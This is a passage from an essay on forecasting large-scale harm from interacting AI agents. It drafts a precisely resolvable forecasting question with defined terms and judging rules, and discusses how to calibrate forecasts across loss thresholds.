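This is 500 times the sceptic's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same doubt would only lower a proponent's estimate of 12.5% to about 11.9%. So the point counts mainly against very low estimates. It doesn't show that the danger is large, since the 1% is a guess and a sceptic could argue for a much lower number.

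These objections are strongest against a single number with no explanation. A researcher can answer most of them by publishing a probability range for each of several possible futures, along with a definition of the event and an estimate of the chance that the reasoning is wrong. Newspapers may still shorten this to one figure, but other researchers will be able to check the full estimate.

### A draft forecasting question

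A forecast is most useful if everyone can later agree on whether the event happened. The following question tries to be precise enough for that:

> Between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2030, will an incident cause at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in direct losses, at least half of which would not have occurred if the AI agents involved had been unable to affect one another?

| Term | Rule |
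|---|---|
| AI agent | An AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. Programs that only follow fixed rules don't count |
| Affect one another | Through messages, shared files, prices or a shared service. Agents that fail at the same time without any such link don't count |
| Incident | All the harm that traces back to one chain of influence among agents |
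| Direct losses | Losses within 90 days of the start, in 2026 dollars. A fall in market prices counts only if it lasts at least 30 days |
| Deliberate attacks | These count, but the judges record whether a person intended the harm |
| Judges | Two people chosen by sceptics, two chosen by proponents, and a chair whom both sides accept. They vote by 31 December 2032, using public evidence |
| Doubtful cases | The answer is no unless at least three judges find that the incident meets every condition |

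Known cases help test the question's wording. The Flash Crash would not count, because it involved simple trading programs and most of the losses didn't last. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents clearly affected one another, but the known harm was far below the threshold. If 500 hospitals' agents all placed absurd orders because of the same flaw, the incident would count only if the orders then made one another worse, for example by causing the supplier to ration. A companion question that didn't require interaction would cover large failures caused only by a shared flaw.

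The rule about deliberate attacks deals with the overlap between categories. A forecaster could give the event a 3% probability and attribute 2 of those percentage points to attacks that people start. Someone interested only in accidents could then use the remaining 1%.

The question is still biased towards no. Companies may keep the evidence private, and judges may hesitate to say what would have happened without the links between agents if they can't rerun the incident to check. A yes would therefore be more informative than a no, and forecasters should estimate both how likely an event is to happen and how likely the judges are to recognise it.

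The outcome of a single question about a rare event is also weak evidence of who forecasts well. If one person gives the event a 1% chance and another gives it 5%, both think it almost equally likely not to happen. Forecasters could answer the same question for losses of $100 million, $1 billion and $100 billion, without the alternative condition about deaths. A forecaster who gives probabilities of 40% for $100 million, 10% for $1 billion, 2.5% for $10 billion and 0.6% for $100 billion expects losses ten times as large to be about four times as rare, which is a heavy tail. Losses that reach the smaller thresholds are more likely to occur within a few years, and a forecaster who did badly on those questions would deserve less trust on the largest.

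Each forecaster should also give two answers, one assuming that by the end of 2029 agents from several companies make over 10% of the decisions in an essential service without human approval, and one assuming that they make under 1%. If a sceptic and a proponent agree on both answers, they disagree only about how quickly companies will connect their agents.
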